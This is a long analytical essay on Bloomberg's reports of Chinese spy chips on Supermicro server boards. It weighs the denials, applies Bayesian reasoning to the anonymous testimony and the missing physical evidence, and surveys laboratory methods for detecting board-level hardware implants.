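Supermicro (2018) said on the day of the first report that it had never found a malicious chip, that no customer had told it of one, and that no government agency had contacted it about the allegations. In 2021 it again said that no agency had contacted it, this time about the investigations described in Bloomberg's second report.

If the 2021 report is right, Supermicro would have had to say that nobody had told it anything, and it could have been sincere. Its statement therefore does little to show whether an investigation took place. The report said that US officials kept their discovery to themselves to learn what the hackers were after. In DatacenterDynamics's summary of the theory, the Chinese government had infiltrated the company or one of its manufacturing partners without the company's knowledge. The FBI had supposedly put some of Supermicro's workers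 under surveillance, and it would hardly have warned their employer.

Supermicro's claim that it had never found a chip deserves more attention, because the company designs the boards and oversees their production. In a letter to customers on 18 October 2018, its chief executive, Charles Liang, and two other executives wrote that the company checked every board and every layer of every board during manufacture, and used X-rays for spot checks. They added that no single employee or team had unrestricted access to a complete design. They meant this as a protection against insiders, but it also means that no single employee could vouch for a whole board.

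Supermicro's claims grew stronger over time. Early on, it told Senators Marco Rubio and Richard Blumenthal only that it had seen no evidence of unauthorised components. The October letter to customers acknowledged how hard it is to prove that something did not happen, but went on to call a successful implant "practically impossible". In a later letter to the same senators, according to BloombergQuint's *Super Micro Tells Lawmakers It Found No Malicious Hardware in Its Products*, a Supermicro executive called it "impossible as a practical matter". That is an engineering argument, which Supermicro's lack of evidence cannot establish. Hudson's demonstration that December refuted the part of it that relied on the secrecy of the design. (The company also hired an outside firm to inspect its boards, and it found no malicious hardware.)

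In May 2019 Supermicro (2019) acknowledged that intruders had got into its network "in past years", but said that they had not affected its products. Neither its press release nor its customer letter of October 2018 had mentioned the intrusions. An intruder inside the network might have been able to reach design files or the software that Supermicro distributed to customers. The admission therefore weakens the argument that outsiders could not have known the design and makes a tainted software update more plausible, but it is not evidence of an added chip.

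Supermicro's 2021 statement also shows that a company that says it has "never been contacted" about an investigation may still have received a question from a partner. The company said that no partner had ever approached it about the alleged investigations. Two paragraphs later, it said that many years earlier an Intel employee had "raised a question that we were not able to verify", and that it had taken steps in response. These statements can both be true if the employee asked about a suspicious file without mentioning an investigation.

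Supermicro had an obvious motive to deny the story. Its shares fell as much as 60 percent during the day on 4 October 2018 and closed 41 percent lower, at $12.60, according to *Stock in Server Company Super Micro Cratered After Report Alleging Chinese Hacking* (Vanian, 2018). An innocent company would have had the same motive, so the motive does not count against Supermicro, but a denial was to be expected whether or not the story was true. The same applies to China's denial in 2021, which called the allegations "attempts to discredit China and Chinese enterprises" (Prucková).

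Supermicro pointed out that several of the agencies said to have investigated it still used its products. This would be good evidence if those agencies had kept its servers in their most sensitive systems, but Prucková notes that the purchases were reportedly for unclassified purposes.

### Officials who saw no evidence

The day after the first report, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said it had "no reason to doubt the detailed assessments made by AWS and Apple" and asked anyone with credible intelligence to get in touch, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Former Legal Chief Bruce Sewell Says FBI 'Never Heard' of Supermicro* (2018). It did not mention Supermicro. The next day, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that, like the NCSC, it had no reason to doubt the companies named in the story, as Reuters' *DHS says no reason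 to doubt firms’ China hack denials* (2018) reported.

Neither DHS nor the NCSC said that it had examined a board or checked the companies' records. Both commented on the companies' credibility. Apple then told Congress that DHS and the NCSC had backed it, and Supermicro told its customers that DHS and GCHQ had questioned the allegations. Treating all four statements as separate evidence would count the companies' own assurances twice. The agencies added only that they knew of no reason to withhold public support from the companies.

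The homeland security secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, went a little further at a Senate hearing on 10 October, saying that her department had no evidence to support the article and was still looking into it. Bloomberg's *U.S. Agency Backs Tech Firms Denying China Hacked Their Systems* (2018) had already reported, citing several people familiar with such cases, that DHS might not take part in FBI counterintelligence inquiries. Bloomberg had an interest in saying so, but if the report was right, DHS could easily have had no evidence even if the case was real.

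Rob Joyce, the NSA's senior adviser on cybersecurity and a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, was better placed to know. He said he had a good understanding of what the government was worried about and working on, and "I don't see it", according to MacRumors' *NSA Senior Advisor Latest to Question Report Claiming China Hacked Apple's Former*. He added that companies were searching frantically and that nobody had found anything. Voskuhl (2018), in *NSA Cyber Official Asks for First-Hand Accounts of Chip Hacking*, reported that Joyce also asked anyone with "first-degree knowledge" to come forward, which would be a strange request if he knew the government already had a specimen.

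*DHS and GCHQ join the China spy BS brigade*, an early commentary, complained that the CIA, which it took to be the likely investigator, had not denied the story, but Bloomberg had attributed the investigation to the FBI. Dan Coats, who oversaw the whole US intelligence community, including the CIA, as Director of National Intelligence, told CyberScoop on 18 October, "We've seen no evidence of that, but we're not taking anything for granted" (*Coats*, 2018). No other official who spoke publicly was formally responsible for so many agencies. Coats did not say whether anyone had searched for evidence on his behalf.

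The NSA was more guarded in 2021. According to Supermicro, the agency stood by its earlier comments and told Bloomberg it "cannot confirm that this incident", or the response to it, "ever occurred". An agency could say this because the incident never happened, because another agency held the records, or because it was not free to discuss them. The NSA also seems to have been answering a question about one episode, since it referred to "this incident", although Supermicro presented the reply as covering Bloomberg's new claims in general.

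### Classification and silence

The FBI, which according to Bloomberg had run the investigation, did not publicly deny the story. At the Senate hearing, its director, Christopher Wray, told Senator Ron Johnson to "be careful what you read". Johnson then asked why the government could not say so if the story was wrong. Wray replied that FBI policy was to neither confirm nor deny the existence of an investigation, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *FBI and DHS testify on Apple spy chip story (transcript)* (2018). He also asked that nobody take his comment to imply that there was one. Wray was careful not to rebut the story, but Supermicro has cited his warning as a rebuttal.

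The FBI's policy of not commenting works only if the FBI applies it to true and false stories alike. If it denied the false ones, refusing to comment on a true one would amount to confirming it. Its silence is therefore almost no evidence for or against the Supermicro allegations.

A private conversation is more informative. In 2017, after Bloomberg told Apple of an open investigation into Supermicro, Apple's then general counsel, Bruce Sewell, called his FBI counterpart, James Baker. By Sewell's account, Baker said he had never heard of it, then checked and told him a day later that "nobody here knows what this story is about". This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's 2021 report, in which Mukul Kumar recalled that the FBI had warned him in 2015. The public record does not show why the accounts differ. Baker's colleagues may not have known about the case, or may not have told him. Baker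 may have been unwilling to reveal it to the lawyer of a company it concerned. Kumar or Sewell may have misremembered a conversation.

An honest senior official might not have known. The US government keeps some classified information in compartments, which are open only to people on an approved list. Even someone with a high security clearance and an important job has no access to a compartment unless the work requires it. Joyce himself said that he could speak only about what he could see from his position. Under the same rules, a company employee with a clearance may work with investigators and not be allowed to tell an uncleared chief executive. Senator Johnson, who chaired the homeland security committee, had learned of the allegations from Bloomberg and complained of "a huge problem of overclassification", according to CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’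 regardless of Bloomberg story*.

Secrecy better explains why officials might have known nothing or said nothing than why Joyce and Coats responded as they did. Both could have declined to comment, as the FBI did, but they chose to cast doubt on the story. They might have done so to protect an operation. But Bloomberg said six current and former national security officials had described the discovery of the chips to its reporters, and it would be odd if Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, had heard nothing about it even after the story became front-page news.

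Some readers suspected that the government had forced Apple to lie. One MacRumors commenter wondered whether officials had told the company to deny everything, including any restriction on what it could say. Known US secrecy orders, such as those attached to national security letters (FBI demands for customer records), forbid disclosure but do not require anyone to publish a falsehood, and a company under such an order can decline to comment. A senior Apple lawyer told BuzzFeed News, "We are not restrained in any way," and answered "No" when asked whether the company was lying in the interests of national security.

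### The legal cost of lying

Joyce said that the companies would "suffer a world of hurt" if regulators found that they had lied. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro are publicly traded. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements about facts that matter to investors, and it can apply to press releases and blog posts as well as official filings. A claimant has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The rule therefore discourages lying but gives little protection against an honest mistake by an executive who was never told about an implant.

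This rule posed the greatest risk to Supermicro, because the fall in its share price showed how much investors cared. Apple and Amazon were so large that a few thousand suspect servers might not have mattered much to their shareholders. Supermicro sent its October 2018 letter to the securities regulator, the SEC, with a *Form 8-K* (2018) stating that the letter was not "filed" for the purposes of Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act. Section 18 gives investors an additional way to sue over false statements in filed documents. The statement is standard for this kind of disclosure, so it is not a sign of bad faith, and it does not remove liability for fraud.

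Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly make a materially false statement to the federal government. For Congress, the section covers only administrative matters and investigations or reviews carried out under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. Apple wrote to the commerce committees apparently on its own initiative, and Supermicro answered questions from two individual senators, so prosecutors might have had trouble applying the section to either letter. The section would more easily cover false answers to Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate commerce committee and wrote to the heads of all three companies. None of the companies' public denials was made under oath, though a lawsuit might produce sworn testimony.

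Section 13(b)(3) of the US Securities Exchange Act contains a national-security exception for companies that cooperate with an agency under a specific written directive, issued by the agency's head on presidential authority. The exception lifts only the duties to keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls, so it does not permit a company to deceive investors in a public statement. Congress could also grant a company immunity afterwards, as it did in 2008 for telephone companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance, but an executive deciding what to say in October 2018 could not have relied on that.

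### Comparing the denials

The table sets each denial against what the speaker could have known and what a false statement might have cost.

| Who | Most definite claim | What they were placed to know | Reason to deny a true report | Cost of a false denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Never found chips or contacted the FBI about them | Its own discoveries, purchases and removals | Reputation, business in China | Fraud suits; possible prosecution over answers to Congress |
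| Amazon | Never found chips; its one outside audit reported none | The audit and its own investigations | Reputation, cloud business in China | Much the same as for Apple |
| Supermicro | Never found chips; an implant is practically impossible | Its designs and factory tests, but not a secret investigation | Sales and share price | Fraud suits from investors with large losses |
| NCSC | No reason to doubt Apple and AWS | Unclear | Avoiding alarm | Loss of credibility |
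| DHS | No evidence supports the article | Perhaps not FBI counter-intelligence cases | Avoiding alarm | Criminal liability for lying to a Senate committee |
| Director of National Intelligence | Has seen no evidence | Work across the agencies, subject to compartments | Protecting an investigation | Loss of credibility |
| NSA | "I don't see it" (2018); cannot confirm (2021) | Its own work and much of other agencies' | Protecting an investigation | Loss of credibility |
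| FBI | None in public | Any investigation it ran | Does not arise | Does not arise |

Apple's and Amazon's denials carry the most weight because they concern the companies' own actions. Without access to a Chinese factory or an FBI file, an Apple executive can find out whether Apple replaced thousands of servers, and an Amazon executive can read the audit that Amazon paid for. The companies also gave details about the number of servers, the ownership of the Beijing data centre, and the version of the web application that the auditors criticised. If any of these details were false, a former employee with a document could have contradicted them.

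The companies could also have said much less. When *The Washington Post* revealed the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme in 2013, Apple, Google and Facebook denied giving agencies "direct access" to their servers, a phrase that left room for other kinds of access. BuzzFeed News contrasted those careful replies with Apple's 2018 statement, which denied that "anything like this" had happened. Krebs on Security (2018) likewise said that the companies had left themselves "little wiggle room". A company that knew Bloomberg was right, and that a specimen and several witnesses existed, would have taken a large risk by publishing such a statement when it could have declined to comment. Named executives signed both the AWS post and the letter to Congress. The most emphatic remarks to BuzzFeed News deserve less weight, because the speakers were anonymous and had less to lose.

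Apple and Amazon both had business in China to protect, as well as the trust of customers who gave them private data. But neither depended on Supermicro's survival, and Apple had stopped buying from it two years earlier.

The denials cover only part of what Bloomberg alleged. After Bloomberg reported an implant at a US telecommunications company, AT&T, Verizon and Sprint all indicated that they were not affected, according to WaterISAC's *Computer Hardware Compromised by China Found in U.S. Telecom*. Bloomberg would not name the company, so these replies could not settle whether another company had been affected. Bloomberg also left unnamed most of the almost 30 companies in its first report, including a major bank, so those companies had no reason to issue denials.

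## How far should testimony move belief when no board has been produced?

Seventeen people confirmed parts of Bloomberg's first report, and the companies it named denied it in detail. Counting the people on each side doesn't settle whether the report is true, because several people relying on the same document provide little more evidence than one, and some people would have said the same thing whatever had happened. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief, can be used to calculate how much these two problems matter.

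### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule needs a definite claim, such as that someone put added chips on Supermicro boards that reached Amazon or Apple. A person's prior odds are the odds they would give the claim before hearing the evidence. Odds of 1 to 99 mean a probability of 1 percent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a certain kind of official would tell a reporter about the chips with a probability of 40 percent if they existed, and 20 percent if they did not, since officials sometimes misunderstand a case or repeat a rumour. The ratio is then 2. The rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so if the prior odds were 1 to 99, the official's word makes them 2 to 99, and the probability rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and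 a ratio below 1 lowers them.

These figures and the probabilities in the other worked examples below are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often officials tell reporters about chips that do not exist. A reader who thinks 1 percent is too low can start from 10 percent, and the same official's testimony then raises the probability to 18 percent.

### Seventeen sources or one briefing

If 17 such people had each learned of the chips separately, the odds would double 17 times, or increase by a factor of 131,072. The probability would rise from 1 percent to more than 99.9 percent. But if all 17 were repeating a single briefing, the other 16 would add no evidence to the first person's account, because they would repeat the briefing whether it was right or wrong. The odds would then double only once, and the probability would be about 2 percent.

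Bloomberg's sources were probably in between, and the result depends mostly on how many separate origins their information had. With a ratio of 3 for each origin, two origins would bring the probability to 8 percent, three to 21 percent and four to 45 percent. In his notes for Securing Hardware, Joe FitzPatrick found almost nothing connecting the Apple sources with the Amazon sources, apart from officials who counted Apple among the victims. He suspected that the reporters had joined two unrelated stories. The gap could also mean that the two groups were independent witnesses, which would strengthen Bloomberg's case. But the FBI warning that Mukul Kumar described and the Air Force briefing that Mike Quinn described may both go back to the same intelligence.

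Witnesses can depend on one another by sharing evidence, conferring, or having similar backgrounds (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025, *The problem of dependency*). All three may apply here. The two people who had read reports about the Amazon chips may have been relying on the same laboratory findings. Darren Mott was passing on what a colleague had told him. According to the 2018 article, intelligence officials had warned the White House in early 2014 that China's military was preparing to put chips on Supermicro boards. Anyone who knew of that warning may have been quick to take an odd component for the expected implant.

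Pilditch and colleagues report that people tend to overlook redundancy in shared evidence, which may partly explain why "17 people" sounded convincing. They also argue that current Bayesian methods cannot properly represent a network of people who talk to one another. No calculation can therefore give the probability that Bloomberg was right, but we can set a limit on what its sources could prove.

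*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates how far agreement among witnesses at a police line-up can raise the probability of guilt. In its example, each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time, so agreement among a few witnesses looks conclusive. But if 1 line-up in 100 is biased, and witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from even odds to 95 percent. After the first few, each further identification lowers the probability of guilt because it makes it more likely that the line-up was biased.

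A mistaken briefing that reached every source, or a reporter who showed sources a description to approve, would have the same effect as a biased line-up. Suppose that, if the claim were false, there was a 5 percent chance that such an error would still produce all 17 confirmations. The combined likelihood ratio then cannot exceed 20, even if the sources were certain to confirm a true claim, and a prior probability of 1 percent cannot rise above 17 percent. This is why FitzPatrick's remark that sources had confirmed "100 percent" of what he described is so damaging. People recalling a real device would probably have contradicted him on something, or mentioned a feature he had not thought of.

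Agreement on an odd detail can be much stronger evidence than agreement on an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, examined how an unlikely report from several independent witnesses can inspire more confidence than a likelier one. Liars seldom invent the same strange story separately. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) therefore assesses two such statements together with a single ratio, the probability of hearing both if the claim is true divided by the probability of hearing both if it is false.

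Bloomberg reported that the chips were grey or off-white and looked like signal couplers. If two people volunteered this description separately, they had very likely seen the same object or picture, but their agreement counts for almost nothing if they only confirmed it when a reporter read it to them. Bloomberg never said which happened.

### The same arithmetic for denials

Supermicro had reason to deny the story whether or not it was true. If it was 95 percent likely to deny a true story and 99 percent likely to deny a false one, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 and lowers a 45 percent belief in the story only to 44 percent. The NSA's statement that it "cannot confirm" the incident, which Supermicro quoted in 2021, is probably not much stronger evidence.

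Apple's and Amazon's denials are more informative because they were specific. Gruber wrote on the day of the first report that Apple's press office would "say nothing before they'd lie". Suppose a company that had found chips would issue such a specific denial 1 time in 10, and a company that had found none would do so 9 times in 10. The likelihood ratio is then one ninth, and a denial lowers a 45 percent belief that the company found chips to about 8 percent.

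That ratio can be applied twice, once for each company, only if the denials were independent. If both companies feared for their business in China, or the government had asked both to protect an operation, one false denial would make a second less surprising.

### The missing board

Schneier argued in November 2018 that if someone had put malicious chips onto motherboards "en masse", a photograph would already have appeared. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) showed that failing to find something can be evidence that it doesn't exist, so the familiar reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is too simple. In one of his examples, if people are less likely to find a fossil of some creature when it never existed than when it did, then failing to find one is evidence that it never existed. But that evidence may be extremely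 weak, because most animals leave no fossils and most existing fossils are still undiscovered.

If there were no chips, nobody could have produced a board with a genuine one, so the absence of such a board was certain. If there were chips, the probability of that absence is 1 minus the chance that a board would have surfaced by now. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the likelihood ratio for the missing board. A 10 percent chance of surfacing gives a ratio of 0.9, which should barely change belief. A 99 percent chance gives 0.01, which would outweigh a good deal of testimony.

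The chance that at least one altered board would surface depends heavily on how many there were. Suppose each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching someone who recognised the chip and published the find. The chance of at least one surfacing would then be 1 percent with 10 boards, 63 percent with 1,000, and 99 percent with 5,000, a number in line with the "thousands" that FBI agents mentioned to Kumar.

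Clive Robinson, who thought a handful of boards might be enough, described a chip that does nothing for its first weeks, then infects one or two neighbouring machines, which slowly infect others. Anyone who found the malware would take it for an ordinary intrusion from outside. Pixel Envy's *Supermicrofragilisticexpialidocious* notes that Bloomberg's 2021 report described chips on "small batches" of boards. If so few boards were altered, the failure to produce one is weak evidence against the claim. But anyone who defends Bloomberg this way has to abandon the thousands of servers in Kumar's warning, and probably most of the almost 30 companies reportedly affected.

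A small batch can still involve many people. Lukas, a commenter on Schneier's 2021 post, argued that a special batch would need so many changes on the assembly line that hundreds of factory workers would know something was going on. On the American side, Bloomberg's account involves testers, company security teams, investigators and the two firms that Mike Janke advised.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, models how the chance that a secret is exposed depends on how many people know it. In this model, each person has a small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year. For N people, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−t × rate). Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. The NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed and the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from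 infected men, both gave about 4 in a million. The FBI's use of unsound forensic methods gave 245 in a million. Grimes later corrected the formula for groups whose size changes, but the version for a constant group stands. The table applies the lowest and highest estimates of p to the 11 years since 2015.

| People able to expose a board | Chance of exposure, lowest rate | Chance of exposure, highest rate | Likelihood ratio of the missing board |
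|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 13% | 0.998 to 0.87 |
| 500 | 2% | 72% | 0.98 to 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 20% | Over 99.9% | 0.80 to below 0.001 |

For a few hundred people, a plausible number here, the missing board could barely change the odds or cut them by more than two thirds. The rates are rough. Grimes assumed that very many people knew each secret, including the entire NSA staff of 30,000, which lowers his estimate of p. But all three of his secrets came out, and excluding secrets that stayed hidden raises the estimate.

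Exposing a secret is also different from producing a board. If Bloomberg was right, the secret leaked in 2018 and only the physical proof stayed hidden. Leaking proof would have been riskier for officials than talking, so the lower rates seem more realistic for them. But US classification does not bind a Chinese factory worker or someone who buys an old server. Robinson expected customers to replace their machines within about five years, so most boards from 2015 have probably left service. Some may well have been resold or scrapped by people who had signed no secrecy agreement.

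A photograph would not have proved much by itself. Patrick Gray of *Risky Business* looked for people who could corroborate the first report and found one, a well-connected contact he had known for about 15 years. In *A podcast on Bloomberg's absolutely wild Supermicro story*, Gray explains that the contact showed him pictures of an unlabelled chip, supposedly from a Supermicro board, and said it was probably a back door. The contact later admitted that the pictures showed different equipment, and that they had found no hardware back doors in Supermicro's. Gray withdrew the claim. Since a trusted contact with pictures gave one podcaster a false confirmation, false confirmations are not very rare, and the ratio for each of Bloomberg's anonymous sources should be lower than it might seem.

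### Four explanations

The full 2018 account is unlikely, although it is the best explanation for the sources' testimony, including the X-rays, the FBI warnings and Janke's account of laboratory work. For it to be true, Apple and Amazon must have published detailed falsehoods or kept the discovery from everyone who checked, and thousands of altered boards must have existed without one reaching the public. Each of these is possible, but the combination is improbable.

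A second possibility is that something real but smaller happened and people garbled it as they passed it on. Bloomberg's own reporting contains good candidates. In the Intel case, according to Pixel Envy, the malware came in a ZIP file from Supermicro's update site and turned up on one server out of thousands, then on one more some months later. Two steel companies outside the United States reportedly received bad firmware from the same site. The 2021 report also includes an example of a well-placed witness garbling a description. A manager of a Marine network in Iraq had testified in court about Lenovo laptops with "a chip encrypted on the motherboard", which makes no sense and was probably meant to be "embedded".

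Harmless parts could also have started the confusion. 9to5Mac's *One of Bloomberg's sources told them Chinese spy chip story "didn't make sense"* (2018) reports that FitzPatrick told Jordan Robertson before publication that manufacturers often put two pieces of silicon in one package, which even an experienced observer could mistake for an implant. He later suggested that the "couplers" were the magnetic parts in ordinary network sockets. A few months earlier, people had mistaken the same kind of part in the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, for a back door.

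Garbling is compatible with the denials and with the missing board. It explains the allegation about Apple, which had an infected driver, better than the one about Amazon, whose known problems were in a web application. But enough retelling could turn a bad update into almost any story, so the fact that garbling fits this one is only weak evidence for it.

A commenter under Schneier's 2021 post guessed that a highly targeted chip attack had hit a US government body, and that the Apple and Amazon parts of the story were false. The companies' denials do not address this version of the added-chip claim, and a handful of boards in government hands could easily stay secret. Quinn's briefing and Janke's account give it some support. The evidence has weakened this version least, partly because it makes few predictions that anyone outside government could check.

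The third explanation is that someone took a mistaken or hypothetical briefing as fact. According to 9to5Mac's *Former cybersecurity specialist at GCHQ says Bloomberg spy chip story based on misunderstanding* (2021), Matt Tait thought a source had misunderstood an FBI "defensive briefing", a warning to possible targets about what China was doing. Ten companies and a municipal utility told Bloomberg they had received warnings naming Supermicro, and none reported finding a chip. If Amazon's pictures came from a research report on possible techniques, as FitzPatrick guessed, there could have been photographs and X-rays without any tampering.

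Kumar's account is difficult to explain as a misunderstood hypothetical, because he remembered a particular chip sending data to China, though the FBI could still have passed on wrong intelligence. Janke's account is harder still to explain that way, because it concerns actual boards. Robert M. Lee, the head of the security firm Dragos, dismissed the 2021 report and said the burden of proof was on the journalists, according to Wccftech. Dragos had received money from Janke's firm, DataTribe, though it is unclear whether Dragos was one of the two companies. Schneier said he knew independently that the Pentagon believed in the threat and was paying for research on it. The Pentagon would have done so under any of the three explanations, so this does not help to choose between them.

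Apple and Intel both acknowledged malware, so the last possibility, that there was no incident at all, is false if taken literally. A weaker version, that the chip story grew entirely out of reporters' questions and FitzPatrick's hypothetical answers, was reasonable in 2018. It became much less reasonable in 2021, when Kumar and Quinn described briefings on the record, because they would have had to invent or badly misremember those briefings for it to be true.

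Some mixture of garbling and mistaken briefings best explains Bloomberg's claims, since they need not all have the same cause. There is an altered Supermicro board to examine only if the reports are right or if there was a small attack on a government body.

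## What would physical proof of an implant consist of?

To prove that an unexplained part on a board is an implant, an investigator would have to show where the board came from, that the part does not belong on it, and that the part gives somebody unauthorised access or control. The investigator would also have to rule out a hoax. Who inserted the part is a separate question, and laboratory work can do much less to answer it.

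Much of the research on these steps started from Bloomberg's first report. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) retold the story as established fact and then reviewed the methods that might have caught the chips. The review is still a useful guide to what each method can detect, although the paper's history is unreliable. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) lists 13 papers on detecting tampering that cite the Bloomberg report as a motive.

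### The specimen and its history

A serial number ties a specimen to the manufacturer's production records, which should give the factory, date and batch. The chain of custody covers everything that happened afterwards. According to River Loop Security, contract manufacturers made Supermicro's boards, a related Taiwanese company called Ablecom stored them, Supermicro assembled the servers in San Jose, the Netherlands or Taiwan, and customers often bought them through distributors. Any of these companies could have altered the board, as could anyone who later repaired, resold or stored the server. A good custody record shortens the list of suspects, but it is not evidence of what the part does.

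Physical evidence that a device was altered may not show who altered it or why when repair records are missing. In autumn 2019, an IT company found that some of its Cisco network switches had stopped working after a software upgrade, and later learned that they were probably counterfeit. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes how the security firm F-Secure examined two of them for backdoors. On one, the team found solder residue around the chip that stored the software. They looked for a repair record, found none, and concluded that somebody had replaced the chip at some point, but they could not tell who had done it or whether it was part of a legitimate repair.

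### Design files and reference boards

The next step is to compare the specimen with its design. The design files list every part and every copper track, so a manufacturer can quickly tell whether the board has a part that isn't in the design. Outsiders seldom have these files. River Loop had no schematics when it examined Supermicro boards in 2018, so its staff traced the connections with high-resolution scans and electrical probes. They looked for anything odd, such as a part that joined two otherwise separate systems, and found no suspicious chips.

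A difference between a board and its design is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove there is an implant. River Loop pointed out that manufacturers substitute parts when prices or supplies change, and leave some positions empty because one board design serves several products. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, bought seven new computer motherboards of the same model and found two legitimate versions, from production lines that used different transistors in one position.

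Investigators can also compare the specimen with a reference board, but if a factory put the same implant on a whole batch, any other board from that batch would match the specimen. Harrison and colleagues note that checking a board against its own earlier measurements has the same weakness, because the factory may have altered it before the first measurement. F-Secure's reference was a switch that came from an authorised distributor and that the manufacturer had confirmed as genuine. That was good enough for finding counterfeits, but testing an allegation against the manufacturer's own factories requires a board from a different factory or a design file from the designer's archive. The factory's copy of the file is unsuitable because Bloomberg alleged that middlemen had persuaded factories to change the designs.

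### Looking at the board and through it

A camera or an optical microscope quickly shows part numbers, solder joints and surface tracks. This will catch a crude addition but may well miss a careful one, because an implant can look just like an ordinary component. The hardware engineer Bunnie Huang made this point in a talk described in Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks* (2019). Software can help with boards that carry hundreds of parts, but in the example Mehta and colleagues showed, their neural network picked out only the capacitors, because they had too few labelled pictures of other parts to train it on. They also reported that accuracy fell significantly outside controlled conditions, as lighting, board colour and the density of parts varied.

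X-rays can show parts that a camera cannot see between the layers of a board, where Bloomberg said one of the chips was. A single X-ray picture shows all the layers on top of one another, so investigators use computed tomography (CT), which combines pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional model, or laminography, a variant suited to flat objects. They can then check the board slice by slice for a shape, or a set of contacts, that the design does not include. An X-ray can show that something is there and what it connects to, but Mehta and colleagues warn that it cannot identify a component by itself, and that these images have false edges where dense and light materials meet.

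The images are getting better. *PSF-Informed Reconstruction* (2026) compared three ways of computing laminography slices of a circuit board. The two standard methods let features from other layers show through and blurred fine detail, while a new filter gave sharper edges. However, the paper compared the results by eye and dealt with faults such as bad solder joints and trapped air bubbles, not implants. *TREX-F* (2025) used CT slices to make a "fingerprint" of a board that a buyer could check. Average accuracy was at least 95 percent, but the average false acceptance rate was 0.1, so the system passed about one in ten of the boards it should have rejected. The tests used an Arduino, a Raspberry Pi and a similar development board, all far simpler than a server board.

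Other kinds of imaging can add some information. Terahertz waves pass through plastic packaging, but the copper in a server board would block them. Sound waves can reveal cracks and hollows, perhaps including a pocket around a buried part. If a scan shows something between the layers, examiners would settle what it is by grinding the board down one layer at a time, photographing each layer, and taking the part out. This destroys the board, so every gentler test has to be finished first.

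### Measuring the power supply

Almost any working chip needs power, and connecting one to a board's power supply changes the supply's impedance, which is how strongly it opposes alternating current at each frequency. Zhu and colleagues measured this impedance from 300 kHz to 3 GHz on boards that were switched off and compared the curves with those of genuine boards.

The researchers had ten Arduino Due boards made, five clean and five with three implants designed in, and their method correctly separated the clean boards from the others. It also detected an ATtiny85, the kind of tiny processor that Elkins had hidden in a firewall, on a board the researchers designed themselves. Among 39 Arduino Uno boards from three makers, all with the same layout, it separated the official boards from the copies without a mistake.

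Five detections out of five is a small sample, since a method that caught only 55 percent of implants would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing as well. The two kinds of board with implants also had only two copper layers, one on each side, so there was no inner layer to hide an implant in. In principle the method should detect a buried chip, because it would also need power, but these experiments did not test that. Harrison and colleagues say that an implant's position, on the surface or between layers, affects how well such measurements work, and that researchers have done little to measure how subtle a realistic implant could be.

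The method also failed in two ways. On one type of development board, Zhu and colleagues compared two genuine boards whose processors were from the same week with a third whose processor was twelve weeks older. The two differed more from the third than one of them did from a board with a recycled processor. A single cut-off would therefore have raised false alarms or missed the recycled part. They responded by modelling each batch separately, which requires genuine boards from each batch. In a simulation, they then hid a chip beside the capacitors that steady the power supply. When they measured from a single point elsewhere on the board, accuracy was at best 52.3 percent, barely better than chance. Measuring between two points on either side of the chip worked much better, but accuracy dropped to 59.3 percent when the points were furthest apart. A chip that took its power from a data line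 might also go undetected, although Zhu and colleagues knew of no reported case.

An investigator without a reference board can try to simulate one. Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024), in *Parasitic Circus*, calculated from design files how their own 242-component board should respond, then measured the real board while adding capacitors to imitate tampering. The difference was usually large. But when the design called for three capacitors, the correct board scored 30 on their scale of mismatch and a board without the third scored 33. The missing capacitor belonged to a neighbouring power supply, which made this a hard test, but a three-point difference is too small to justify accusing a factory of espionage. Saadat Safa and colleagues say that a mismatch doesn't necessarily point to tampering and that finding the cause takes further work.

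These accuracy figures are hard to compare or to apply to a real implant, because most researchers build their own test cases. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (Hoque, Yang and colleagues, 2020) warned that this weakens the evaluations and offered a standard set of altered board designs. In 2024, Harrison and colleagues found that most teams still used different tests. Research on chips is somewhat ahead. *ChipletQuake* (2025), which describes sensing impedance from inside a chip, tested this on a published malicious circuit that leaks an encryption key through its power consumption.

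### Opening the part

Bloomberg's chips reportedly resembled signal couplers, a kind of component that doesn't need a processor or a program. If a laboratory dissolved the casing of such a part and found logic and memory inside, it would be very hard to think of an innocent reason for the disguise. This may be the most persuasive single result a laboratory could get, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole circuit.

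Working out what the circuit does is slower. The usual method is to grind or etch the chip away one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and trace the wiring. *SAMSEM* (2026) describes software for reading the metal lines, trained and tested on images of 14 different chips, and notes that a working circuit diagram can be recovered only if there are very few errors. If the part runs a program, its stored code may be easier to read and more revealing, unless the designer has locked the memory.

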